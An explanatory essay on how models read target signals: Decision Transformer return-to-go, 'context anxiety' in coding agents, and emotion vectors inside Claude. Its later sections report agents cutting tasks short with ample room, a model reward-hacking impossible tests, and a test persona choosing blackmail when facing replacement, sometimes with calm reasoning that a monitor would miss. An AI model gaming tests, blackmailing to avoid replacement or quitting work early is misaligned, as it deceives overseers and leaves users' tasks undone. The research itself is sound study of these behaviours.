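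A recording is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The researchers replace each reward with the *return-to-go*, which is all the reward still to come in that recording:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

The network reads a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action, and learns to predict each action from what came before it. Training penalises wrong predictions regardless of whether the action was good. To use the network, an operator sets the first return-to-go to a target, and the program subtracts the reward earned at each step. If the target is 30 and the first step earns 3, the next return-to-go is 27.

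*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says the desired return "acts like a command". It also resembles a hunger variable, since it falls as the agent collects reward and an observer could read it as how much more reward the agent is seeking. The main difference is that an operator sets the desired return, whereas hunger comes from a body or a battery. In both cases, the network sees the variable along with its recent history.

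### How history can give the return away

In a hypothetical example, each recording of a walking robot lasts ten steps. Half the recordings come from a cautious policy that always takes short strides, worth 1 point each, and half from a fast policy that always takes long strides, worth 3 points each.

| Step | Return-to-go, cautious recording | Previous stride | Return-to-go, fast recording | Previous stride |
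|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none | 30 | none |
| 2 | 9 | short | 27 | long |
| 3 | 8 | short | 24 | long |
| 4 | 7 | short | 21 | long |
| 10 | 1 | short | 3 | long |

Only the return-to-go can predict the first stride. From the second step on, the previous stride predicts the next one just as well as the return-to-go does, much as elapsed time matched hunger in the worked example. A network that ignored the return-to-go would get the first stride right half the time and the other nine right every time, for an accuracy of 95 per cent. With 1,000 steps, its accuracy would be 99.95 per cent.

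Suppose the operator asks for 30 points, then lowers the total to 16 after three long strides (9 points). The remaining target is now 7, which at this step is associated with short strides. A network that used the remaining target would slow down and finish on 16, while one that used its previous strides would finish on 30, with the remaining target at −14.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general rule. If *s* is the current state together with the history, an ideal network predicts action *a* at return *g* with probability

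$$P(a\mid s,g)=P(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

where every probability on the right comes from the recordings. Suppose that after some history the recorded agents went left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent. If a return of 100 followed either choice in 20 per cent of cases, the fraction is 1 and a target of 100 changes nothing. If it followed left in 20 per cent of cases and right in 60 per cent, the same target raises the probability of going right from 30 to 56 per cent.

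Chen and colleagues found some evidence that history matters. When they gave the network only the current step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on the Atari game Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. They suggest, but did not test, that history may help the network identify which policy made a recording. If so, the same history also contains evidence about the return.

### Close tracking, then large errors

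The first results on target-following were encouraging. Chen and colleagues varied the target widely and found that the model's returns were highly correlated with it on every task. The match was almost perfect on Pong and on two simulated walking bodies, HalfCheetah and Walker. On the game Seaquest, the model could sometimes exceed the best return in its recordings when given a higher target.

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found much larger errors. They wanted one model that could play at any requested level, for example as a game opponent for both beginners and experts. They trained a Decision Transformer on recordings of a simulated four-legged body called Ant. Whatever total they requested, the remaining target fell in nearly a straight line and ended far below zero, because the agent kept collecting reward after meeting its target, like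 the robot that finished on −14.

They trace the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. The network predicts each action from the position of the current state, and the return-to-go can reach that position only through attention. Attention scores add up to one, so the more attention states and actions receive, the less is left for the return-to-go. In the first layer of the Ant model, the return-to-go received very little attention.

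This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an attention score measures how much a position contributes to a mixture rather than how much the action depends on it. Later layers could also behave differently.

The redesigned network, RADT, processes states and actions separately from the returns-to-go. It then adds an attention step that can read only returns-to-go, so the scores have nowhere else to go. Another component normalises each state or action vector *x* and adjusts it using the return-to-go from the same step:

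$$x'=(1+\gamma)\otimes \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)+\beta$$

Small networks compute the scaling γ and the shift β from the return-to-go. The symbol ⊗ means element-wise multiplication. On the Ant recordings, the second component alone cut the error to 19 per cent of the original, the attention step alone to 42 per cent, and both together to 15 per cent.

The table shows the average gap between target and obtained return for seven evenly spaced targets, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. "Medium" recordings come from a policy of middling skill. "Medium-replay" recordings come from all of an agent's training up to that level, so their returns vary more.

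| Recordings | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Breakout | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

RADT reduced the error by 44.6 per cent across all twelve sets of walking recordings and by 65.5 per cent across four Atari games. An agent that earned the same return whatever its target would score at least 28.6 on this scale. The original model scored 23.2 on Ant, which suggests that the target had some influence, though a weak one.

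Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simplified the Decision Transformer's input in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*. They argue that earlier return-to-go values add nothing useful once the network has the history of observations and actions, because each value differs from the next only by a reward already received. Their network processes that history first and then uses the latest return-to-go to adjust the predicted action. It outscored the original Decision Transformer, but this does not show that it would stop at a low target.

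### A penalty for ignoring the target

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, May 2026) instead attributes the problem to ordinary training, which treats the target as one more number in the input and doesn't require a higher target to produce a better action. Several Decision Transformer variants missed their targets by wide margins, and on HalfCheetah the returns hardly changed with the target.

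Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a critic *Q* that estimates the future reward from an action. During training they shift the target by a random amount δ and compare the new action $a^{\delta}$ with the original action *a*. They want

$$\operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,\bigl[Q(s,a^{\delta})-Q(s,a)\bigr]\ge 0$$

so that raising the target never leads to an action the critic rates lower. When the order is wrong, the network pays a penalty equal to the difference. The critic is itself learned, so if it ranked actions wrongly, this training would enforce the wrong order.

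Yang and Zhang measured the root-mean-square gap between target and obtained score, where 100 is an expert's score. Averaged over nine sets of recordings, the gap was 21.39 for the Decision Transformer, 18.58 for RADT and 9.01 for Q-ALIGN DT. Part of Q-ALIGN DT's gain came from an added convolution layer, without which its average gap was about 12.8. RADT did better than Q-ALIGN DT on two of the nine sets. Two older methods did worst, at 34.22 and 32.81, because they use a critic to push for high reward whatever the target.

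With the new model, HalfCheetah also ran faster when the target was higher. Yang and Zhang could make it run at chosen speeds by adjusting only the target, although the model had not been trained on that task. The model scored −142.3 on the task, compared with −764.6 for the Decision Transformer (0 is perfect).

### Neglect, unattainable targets and chance

A model that misses its target may still be using it, because the recordings may contain no way to earn that much reward. Yang and Zhang's targets covered the benchmark's whole range, including scores far above any in some recordings.

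We can roughly separate the two causes by assuming evenly spaced targets from 0 to 100 and treating each method's best reported score on the medium HalfCheetah recordings as its ceiling.

| Method | Ceiling | Error if it always scored its ceiling | Error if it hit every target up to its ceiling | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 42.6 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 65.3 | 32.7 | 11.8 | 12.4 |

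The Decision Transformer's error is close to that of an agent that ignores its target. Most of Q-ALIGN DT's remaining error could come from targets it was unable to reach.

The results on the medium-replay recordings of HalfCheetah are less clear. The two predictions for the Decision Transformer are 31.8 and 29.2, and the measured error of 30.9 lies between them. But Tanaka and colleagues kept their targets within the range of the recordings and found an error of only 7.2 on the same data. The almost perfect match that Chen and colleagues reported also came from medium-replay recordings. The 2021 and 2026 results may therefore differ largely because the later tests used target scores that a model could not learn to reach from the recordings.

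A return may be possible but too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case in which the better first action stands out only among recordings with very high returns. If episodes last 20 steps, fewer than one recording in ten billion would have such a return.

Chance can make a model miss its target even when it uses the number fully and has unlimited data. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with three actions that the recorded agents chose equally often. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third never pays exactly 1. Among recordings that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third won the gamble, so a model told to earn 1 copies that mixture. Its average return is

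$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)=-0.17$$

although it could have earned 1 every time. Paster and colleagues' remedy groups recordings by what the agent did, apart from luck, and labels each group with its average return. In their gambling test, the best average return rose from −0.02 with ordinary targets to 1.0 with the new labels.

The three causes produce different patterns. If the target barely influences the model, changing only the target has little effect, even within the range of the recordings. If the target is unattainable, returns track lower targets but level off as the target rises. If chance is the cause, the model's actions change with the target, but its average return falls short of a target that many recordings reached.

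### How a target can imply a false belief

In the gambling game, chance acts after the agent chooses. A related problem arises when something hidden influenced the recorded choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices does not know where the prize is, so it picks at random. But in every recording the opened box held the prize, so once the model has picked a box it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

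They point out that choosing a desired return is also an action, and that conditioning on it can mislead in the same way. Suppose a delivery driver hears on the radio each morning whether the short road is open. On half the days it is open, and the driver takes it and earns 10. On the other days the driver takes a detour and earns 6. A robot is trained on recordings of these trips but has no radio. If an operator sets its target to 10, the matching recordings all come from days when the road was open, so the robot takes the short road every day. It earns nothing when the road is closed, so it averages 5 a day. With a target of 6, it would take the detour every day and earn 6.

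In symbols, with do(·) marking a value that someone sets rather than observes,

$$P(\text{open}\mid \text{return}=10)=1,\qquad P(\text{open}\mid do(\text{target}=10))=0.5$$

The robot acts as if the road were open, whether or not its network represents the road. Its displayed target still accurately shows how much reward it is trying to earn.

The same mistake can make an early action self-reinforcing. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert who usually picks the best of five slot-machine arms, then let the model choose for 20 rounds without telling it which arm was best. In one run it chose arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was best, because it treated its own early choices as if the expert had made them. The walking robot could likewise treat one accidental long stride as evidence that it was continuing a fast recording.

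The effect is small when observations reveal the hidden fact. If the robot could see a barrier across the short road, it would learn nothing more from its target about whether the road was open.

### What would show a hidden estimate of return

A robot that keeps taking long strides when its remaining reward target is −14 is not following that target. It may just be repeating its last stride, which requires no estimate of future reward.

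Transformers can form such an estimate. Chen and colleagues trained a variant to predict return as well as actions in a game where the agent must pick up a key in one room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. The model revised its prediction during the episode and attended strongly to the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door. But they trained it to make this prediction and did not test whether the prediction influenced its actions.

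For the walking robot, a good test would add a third kind of recording, in which a policy takes short strides so quickly that it also earns 3 points a step. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish high returns from low ones using only the long-striding and cautious recordings, then apply it to the quick-stepping ones. The probe should read high if it has found an estimate of return and low if it has found only stride length. The researchers would have to give the network a low target during this test, because otherwise the probe might be reading a copy of the target, a problem that Hayes's energy probes also faced.

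Researchers would then need to show that the estimate affects behaviour. One way is *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity. They could hold the history and target fixed and add the pattern that the probe associates with low return. A long-striding robot should then shorten its strides whether the network acts on an estimate of return or the pattern stands only for stride length. A quick-stepping robot should slow its rhythm in the first case but keep its pace in the second.

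## Language models that misjudge how much room they have left

A Decision Transformer receives a running total of the reward it still has to collect. Some language models receive a similar count of how much more text they can read and write. A low count should prompt the model to finish up, as a low battery should send a robot to its charging point. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, sometimes hurried or stopped early with plenty of room left. Engineers called this behaviour "context anxiety", a term that implies nothing about whether the model has feelings.

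### Tokens, windows and budgets

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different models split the same text differently. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Lost in Context* that a line such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C" takes about 25 tokens in Claude models and about 13 in others.

A model's *context window* is the most text it can work with at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and the reply it is writing. Sonnet 4.5 normally had a window of 200,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, its newest models have a million, which Anthropic compares to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A *token budget* is the amount a model is told it can use, which may differ from the real limit. Developers can also cap how many tokens a model writes per reply.

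When a model receives a count of its remaining tokens, that count works as a drive variable for urgency, and developers can read it too. A hidden estimate would be the model's own sense of how much room is left, perhaps formed from the length of the conversation or the amount of work done. To decide whether to continue, the model must also judge how much room the rest of the task needs. An agent that has 100,000 tokens left and needs 80,000 to finish will stop too early if it estimates that only 70,000 remain or that finishing will take 110,000.

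### Sonnet 4.5 inside a coding agent

The first detailed account is Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). Cognition makes Devin, an agent that plans, writes and tests software over many steps. The company found that Sonnet 4.5, unlike earlier models, changed its behaviour as its context window filled. It ran many tool calls in parallel early on, then became more cautious near the limit, wrote more notes and hurried to finish its fixes.

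The model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room left. This would have been sensible if the limit were close. Its estimates of the tokens left were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition gave no figures for how often the model stopped early or how far off its estimates were.

Cognition's engineers tried telling the model at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early, but they had to repeat the reminder at the end. Anthropic offered developers a similar instruction at the time, and its *Prompting best practices* still includes it. Cognition then switched on a trial version with a million-token window but capped the agent's use at 200,000 tokens, and the model behaved normally.

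### What the remedy says about the display

Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, documentation from the same period, describes the budget information that Sonnet 4.5 received. At the start of a conversation, a tag gave the total, which was 200,000 tokens by default, 500,000 for some business customers and a million in the trial version. After each tool call, a message gave the number of tokens used and remaining. Anthropic intended this to keep the model working to the end without guessing how many tokens it had left.

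Cognition's remedy therefore probably changed the number of remaining tokens shown to the agent. After 120,000 tokens, the standard message would show 80,000 remaining, while the trial version's would show 880,000. Because of Cognition's cap, the agent had 80,000 left in both cases. Its behaviour still changed, which suggests that it was acting on the limit it believed it had.

This does not show that the model had been ignoring a correct display. Suppose the task needs 60,000 more tokens, and consider two hypothetical models:

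| Model | Display gives 80,000 of 200,000 | Display gives 880,000 of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the display correctly, but hurries when less than half the budget remains | 40% left, so it hurries | 88% left, so it carries on |
| Estimates the room left at half the displayed figure | estimates 40,000, so it hurries | estimates 440,000, so it carries on |

The remedy works on both models, although the first is merely too cautious and only the second has an estimate that conflicts with its display. The remedy's success is evidence against a third kind of model, which judges its remaining room only from the length of the conversation, because changing the display would not have affected such a model.

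Cognition's report of low estimates favours the second model. A model that repeated the latest message about its remaining tokens would have given the right figure, or one slightly too high if it had used more tokens since then. But Cognition did not report which messages the model had received when it gave its estimates, or how the engineers obtained those estimates. Cognition reported that the model stopped early and gave wrong estimates, but did not show that the model could see a correct figure or that the estimates caused it to stop.

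### Worry on the Tower of Hanoi

Igbinedion and colleagues at MIT measured how models estimate the room a task needs. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so the length of a full answer is known in advance. Two disks need 3 moves and twelve need 4,095.

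Six models each attempted 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from two disks to twelve, and had to write out every move. API errors reduced the 1,620 attempts to 1,585. A language model judge read the reasoning before each answer and looked for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. The researchers classed a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up, citing a lack of room, and as capability-driven if it tried and got the answer wrong.

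Each model was shown its finished answer and asked how many tokens it contained, not counting the reasoning. Models overestimated by about 24 per cent on average when they had expressed worry, and underestimated by 19 per cent when they had not.

The researchers then estimated how worry related to accuracy:

$$Y_{idm}=\alpha+\beta C_{idm}+\mu_m+\gamma_d+\varepsilon_{idm}$$

Here *Y* records whether model *m* solved problem *i* with *d* disks, and *C* records whether it expressed worry. $\mu_m$ and $\gamma_d$ adjust for differences between models and between puzzle sizes, and ε is the remaining error. After these adjustments, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the model expressed worry (β = −0.153). Among the 1,007 correct answers, those with expressed worry used about 2,320 (54 per cent) more tokens.

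| Model | Anxiety-driven share of failures | Average accuracy | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% | 64,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% | 60,000 |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 74% | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% | 64,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% | 65,536 |

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate what a task needs. This is hard to establish from their measurement because the models counted the tokens in an answer after finishing it, rather than forecasting its length beforehand. Giving up could also cause the overestimate. For example, a model that wrote only the first hundred moves and then guessed the length of the whole solution would appear to have greatly overestimated.

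An error of 24 per cent also seems too small to explain much of the early stopping. If a model judges its limit correctly, such an error matters only when the task needs more than 1/1.24, or 81 per cent, of the room. A ten-disk answer takes about 1,023 × 13 = 13,300 tokens, which is 22 per cent of DeepSeek R1's limit of 60,000. A model that overestimated this need by 24 per cent would still expect to use only 27 per cent of the limit, leaving plenty of space for reasoning. At twelve disks the same error matters, because it turns a need of 53,200 tokens into an estimate of 66,000, which is above the limit. On smaller puzzles, models may have underestimated the limit. The prompt did not mention it, and the researchers did not ask about it.

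Some of the worry may have been correct. At 25 tokens a move, a twelve-disk answer would take a Claude model about 102,000 tokens, far more than its limit of 64,000. (The figure of 25 may be too high, since Sonnet 4.5 reportedly solved 2 per cent of these problems.)

The panel of six judge models that measured worry made errors. Its false-positive rate was 21.2 per cent and its false-negative rate was 20.0 per cent when compared with the consensus of three people who labelled 50 samples of reasoning. Those people agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to mention length, which could account for part of the 54 per cent. In a second task, finding the shortest path across a grid, worry was again associated with lower accuracy, but correct answers that included worry were shorter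 than those without it.

The judges could detect worry only when a model wrote about it. They would have missed a model that cut its work short without saying so, or an internal change that didn't show in the text, such as the pattern linked to desperation that researchers have seen inside Claude when tokens run low.

### Why the two accounts of Sonnet 4.5 differ

Only 10.7 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's failures were anxiety-driven, though Cognition's account might suggest it would be near the top of the table. Sonnet 4.5 failed about 28 per cent of the problems, so anxiety-driven failures made up roughly 3 per cent of all its attempts, compared with about 23 per cent for Sonnet 3.7.

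The two results are compatible because the tasks were so different. Devin works for hours and gradually fills its window, and each of its many tool calls brings a new message about the remaining tokens. The puzzle took a single reply with no tools, so Sonnet 4.5 would have seen its total budget but no countdown. Cognition also noticed shortcuts and unfinished work whether or not the model gave a reason, while Igbinedion and colleagues counted only failures for which the model gave one.

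Sonnet 3.7 received no budget messages, yet it had the largest share of anxiety-driven failures. A model can therefore express worry about running out of room without seeing a budget display. Sonnet 3.7 had no displayed drive for its estimate to contradict, so the study cannot show it acting against one.

### Training on reasoning without worry

Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to reduce the worry in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They collected reasoning that had led to correct answers, discarded any that expressed worry, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. In one experiment, they trained it only on puzzles with an even number of disks and tested it on puzzles with an odd number. For comparison, they trained another copy on correct reasoning that hadn't been filtered for worry.

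| Disks | Worry rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy of the comparison copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 2% | 96.7% → 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 28% → 12% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 | 63% → 34% | 3.3% → 6.7% | 0% |

Worry fell by more than half on the two smaller puzzles and by nearly half on the largest, but accuracy rose much less. With seven disks, the model solved about one more problem in thirty, so most of the failures there must have had another cause. The largest gain came on 5-by-5 grids, a task the model had not trained on, where accuracy rose from 3.3 to 30.0 per cent. The comparison copy reached 23.3 per cent on the same grids, so removing the worry accounts for only a small part of the gain.

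There is some evidence that training on worry-free text did more than teach the model to leave worry out of its reasoning. The trained model may have kept trying for longer, since its responses ran to as many as 38,000 tokens even on problems it got wrong. The researchers' explanation would also predict more accurate token estimates, but they did not report whether the estimates improved.

### Context resets and newer models

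Anthropic's engineers saw context anxiety in their own coding agents. The usual way to deal with a filling window is *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. In a post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic reports that compaction was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers had to use *context resets*, which clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handover. Resets solved the problem but made each run slower, more complicated and more expensive.

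Compaction frees a large part of the window, so an agent that tracked the real length of its context should have slowed down again, but this one did not. The summary still described hours of work, which may have led the model to act as if it were running out of room. The engineers did not report what token counts the model received after compaction, so an outdated display could also explain the behavior.

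Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone when the engineers switched to Claude Opus 4.5, and that the resets had become "dead weight". The post on coding agents is slightly more cautious, saying the new model had "largely removed" the behaviour. Opus 4.5 may have judged its remaining room better. But Anthropic's current documentation lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as automatically receiving budget messages. Unless the engineers added their own countdown, Opus 4.5 was working without one, and the lack of a countdown may explain the change.

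Evidence from a later model supports this explanation. In very long sessions, Claude Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over its work or cuts back the work it had planned. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, this happens most often when the surrounding software shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide such counts where they can, and otherwise to tell the model that it has ample room. The model seems to overreact to the count in these sessions, whereas in a full case of divergence the model would disregard the count.

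*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, November 2026) describes tests of four recent models. Each had a live gauge of context use and a tool for replacing old parts of the context with a summary. When the context neared a limit of 64,000 tokens, the software sent a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 then mostly submitted an answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly made room and continued. The warning was accurate, so Opus 5.5 had not misjudged how much room it had left, although it could have made more.

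The researchers had told the models to consider summarising only when the context was 85 per cent full. Without that instruction, Opus 5.5 made its first summary at a median of 16 per cent of a 128,000-token budget, with about 107,000 tokens still free. Kimi K3 made its first at 29 per cent, compared with about 84 per cent with the instruction.

Devoto and colleagues also call this context anxiety. It looks like divergence, because the models acted as if room were short while the gauge showed plenty, though a model can have other reasons to keep its context short. Models tend to use long contexts less accurately, and Kimi K3's training penalised overlong work. Early summarising did not noticeably change Opus 5.5's accuracy, but at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than when the software decided when to summarise.

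### Varying the stated budget and the real length

In all of these cases, the stated budget and the real length of the context changed together, or nobody recorded one of them. A conflict test would vary them separately. Sonnet 4.5 is no longer available on Anthropic's own platforms, but many newer Claude models support the feature described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*. A developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model receives a running countdown. The budget is advisory, and the model can exceed it. A separate setting enforces the output limit, so an experimenter can state a false budget without changing how much the model can write.

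Suppose a model must make 40 small, independent repairs to a program, which together need about 40,000 tokens. The model has a window of a million tokens, and the experimenter fills either 100,000 or 900,000 of them with earlier work before the task begins. The countdown shows either 900,000 or 100,000 tokens remaining. The model has enough room to finish in every case, so stopping early is always a mistake.

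| Context already used | Stated as remaining | Model that follows the countdown | Model that follows the length of its context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 900,000 | finishes | finishes |
| 900,000 | 100,000 | stops early | stops early |
| 900,000 | 900,000 | finishes | stops early |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | stops early | finishes |

The countdown currently also subtracts earlier turns that are still in the context. To display the right figure, the experimenter would have to set the total to 1.8 million tokens in the third row and 200,000 in the fourth.

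Real models will probably fall between the two patterns. For example, a model might stop early in 10, 70, 50 and 30 per cent of runs, in the order of the rows. Adding 800,000 tokens of earlier work would then raise the rate by 40 percentage points at either stated budget, while lowering the stated budget by the same amount would raise it by 20 points at either context length. Both would affect how often the model stops early, but context length would have twice the effect.

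The experimenter should count the repairs the model attempts, whether or not they succeed, because a long context can also make it do each one badly. The experimenter should also vary the form of the earlier work. If 900,000 tokens of documents have no effect but the same amount of text spread over hundreds of tool calls makes the model stop, its hidden estimate probably depends on the number of steps rather than tokens.

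Asking the model how much room it has left could change its behaviour, so the experimenter should save copies of the conversation at several points and ask only the copies. The experimenter could ask a second copy how many tokens the remaining repairs will need. Unlike the estimates in the MIT study, these answers would come before the model stops. If early stopping coincided with low estimates of room despite a correct countdown, the model would be underestimating its room, as Cognition described. Correcting the countdown would not help if early stopping coincided with high estimates of need, and developers would have to improve the model's judgement of the work.

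## Desperation inside Claude that its text did not show

In the Tower of Hanoi study, the judges could count a model as worried only if it wrote about its worry. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) instead measured the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had hurried to finish its work inside Devin, and describes patterns corresponding to emotion words such as "desperate". When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more often on programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm. Anthropic calls such patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people, but it does not claim that Claude feels anything.

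### From stories to a vector

At each token, the activity in one layer of a network is a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a list of the same length that represents how the activity changes when the text involves a particular emotion. The researchers wanted a vector for each of 171 words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, later repeated the procedure on another model and set out its steps:

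1. Claude writes 12 short stories for each combination of an emotion word and one of 100 topics, without using the word itself. This gives 171 × 100 × 12 = 205,200 stories.
2. The researchers feed each story back through the model and record the activity about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They average over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They average the results for each emotion, then subtract the average for all 171. This removes whatever the stories have in common.
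4. They record the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues, find the main directions in which it varies, and remove those directions from every emotion vector.

Let $u_e$ be the vector for emotion *e* after step 3, and let $p_1,\dots,p_K$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that together account for half of the variation in the neutral text. The cleaned vector is

$$v_e=u_e-\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_e\cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

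Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers and the "desperate" vector was (3, 4) before cleaning. If neutral dialogues varied mainly in the first number, perhaps because some had longer sentences, then *p* = (1, 0). Cleaning would change the vector to (0, 4), so long sentences alone would no longer make a text look desperate.

### What the vectors respond to

The researchers checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents and found that each vector was most active on passages that clearly involved its emotion. To rule out a response to emotional wording alone, they also wrote prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

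In a third check, the researchers offered the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, some appealing and some repugnant. The model tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with those vectors while the model read an option made it more likely to prefer that option.

The vectors are better at marking emotional passages than individual words. In Hollowell's replication, at least 52 per cent of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on it only 6.1 per cent of the time.

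Anthropic also found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, rather than a lasting state of the assistant. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the "afraid" vector's activation can follow the character's fear and then return to its earlier level when the story ends. The vectors do not appear to measure a store of desperation that persists between readings, as a robot's battery charge does. When a reading rises over a long task, the growing record of failures in the conversation may be enough to explain it.

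### Failed tests and a shrinking token budget

Deep into one coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed how quickly it was using its token budget. Engineers had reported context anxiety in this kind of situation, but the example does not show whether the activation made Claude hurry or stop early.

The researchers studied the effect on behaviour by giving Claude coding tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. In one, Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut.

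If, for example, every test list is evenly spaced, a function can find the sum by multiplying the number of items by the average of the first and last. This gives the correct sum for 2, 4, 6, 8 (4 × 5 = 20), but it gives 22 for 2, 4, 6, 9, which add up to 21. Such a function passes the tests without doing the job, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

The "desperate" reading was low during Claude's first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when Claude considered cheating. It fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

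### Blackmail under steering

A reading that rises before an action may not have caused it, so the researchers also steered the model. One set of trials used a test from earlier Anthropic research, in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

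The "desperate" vector first activated when the model read other people's desperate emails, including one where the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It activated again when the model reasoned about its own position ("only 7 minutes remain") and decided on blackmail. A panel connected to this vector would have shown desperation both times, although the first time it would have reflected the executive's situation rather than the model's.

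An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22 per cent of trials, though the released model rarely does so. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate rose to 72 per cent with more desperation and less calm, and fell to zero with less desperation and more calm. As they describe it, both vectors changed at once, so these figures do not show how much each contributed.

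Other emotions also affected how often the model chose blackmail. Weakening "nervous" made blackmail more common, as if the model had lost a reason to hesitate. Moderate steering with "anger" did too, but with stronger steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage. Blackmail could therefore have been likely even when the reading for desperation was low.

### As much cheating, with and without outbursts

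The researchers then steered the model on a set of impossible coding tasks. It cheated more often when steered toward "desperate" and less often when steered toward "calm".

The text differed depending on how the researchers had increased the cheating. When they weakened "calm", the model wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning looked composed and methodical, with no visible sign of emotion.

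A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each kind of steering pushes the model towards cheating and towards emotional wording by different amounts, and outbursts appear only when the push towards emotional wording exceeds 1. The steering strength is 2 in both cases.

| Steering | Push towards cheating | Push towards emotional wording | Outbursts |
|---|---|---|---|
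| Less calm | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | yes |
| More desperation | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | no |

A real network is unlikely to separate the two effects so neatly. But if an internal pattern affects actions and wording through partly separate routes, the wording doesn't reliably show how strong the pattern is.

If cheating also increased when Claude's text stayed composed, frantic outbursts cannot fully explain the increase. They might still make cheating more likely, because a language model reads its own earlier text as it continues. A monitor that looked for signs of distress would have missed the composed cheating, though someone checking the model's code or reasoning might have caught it.

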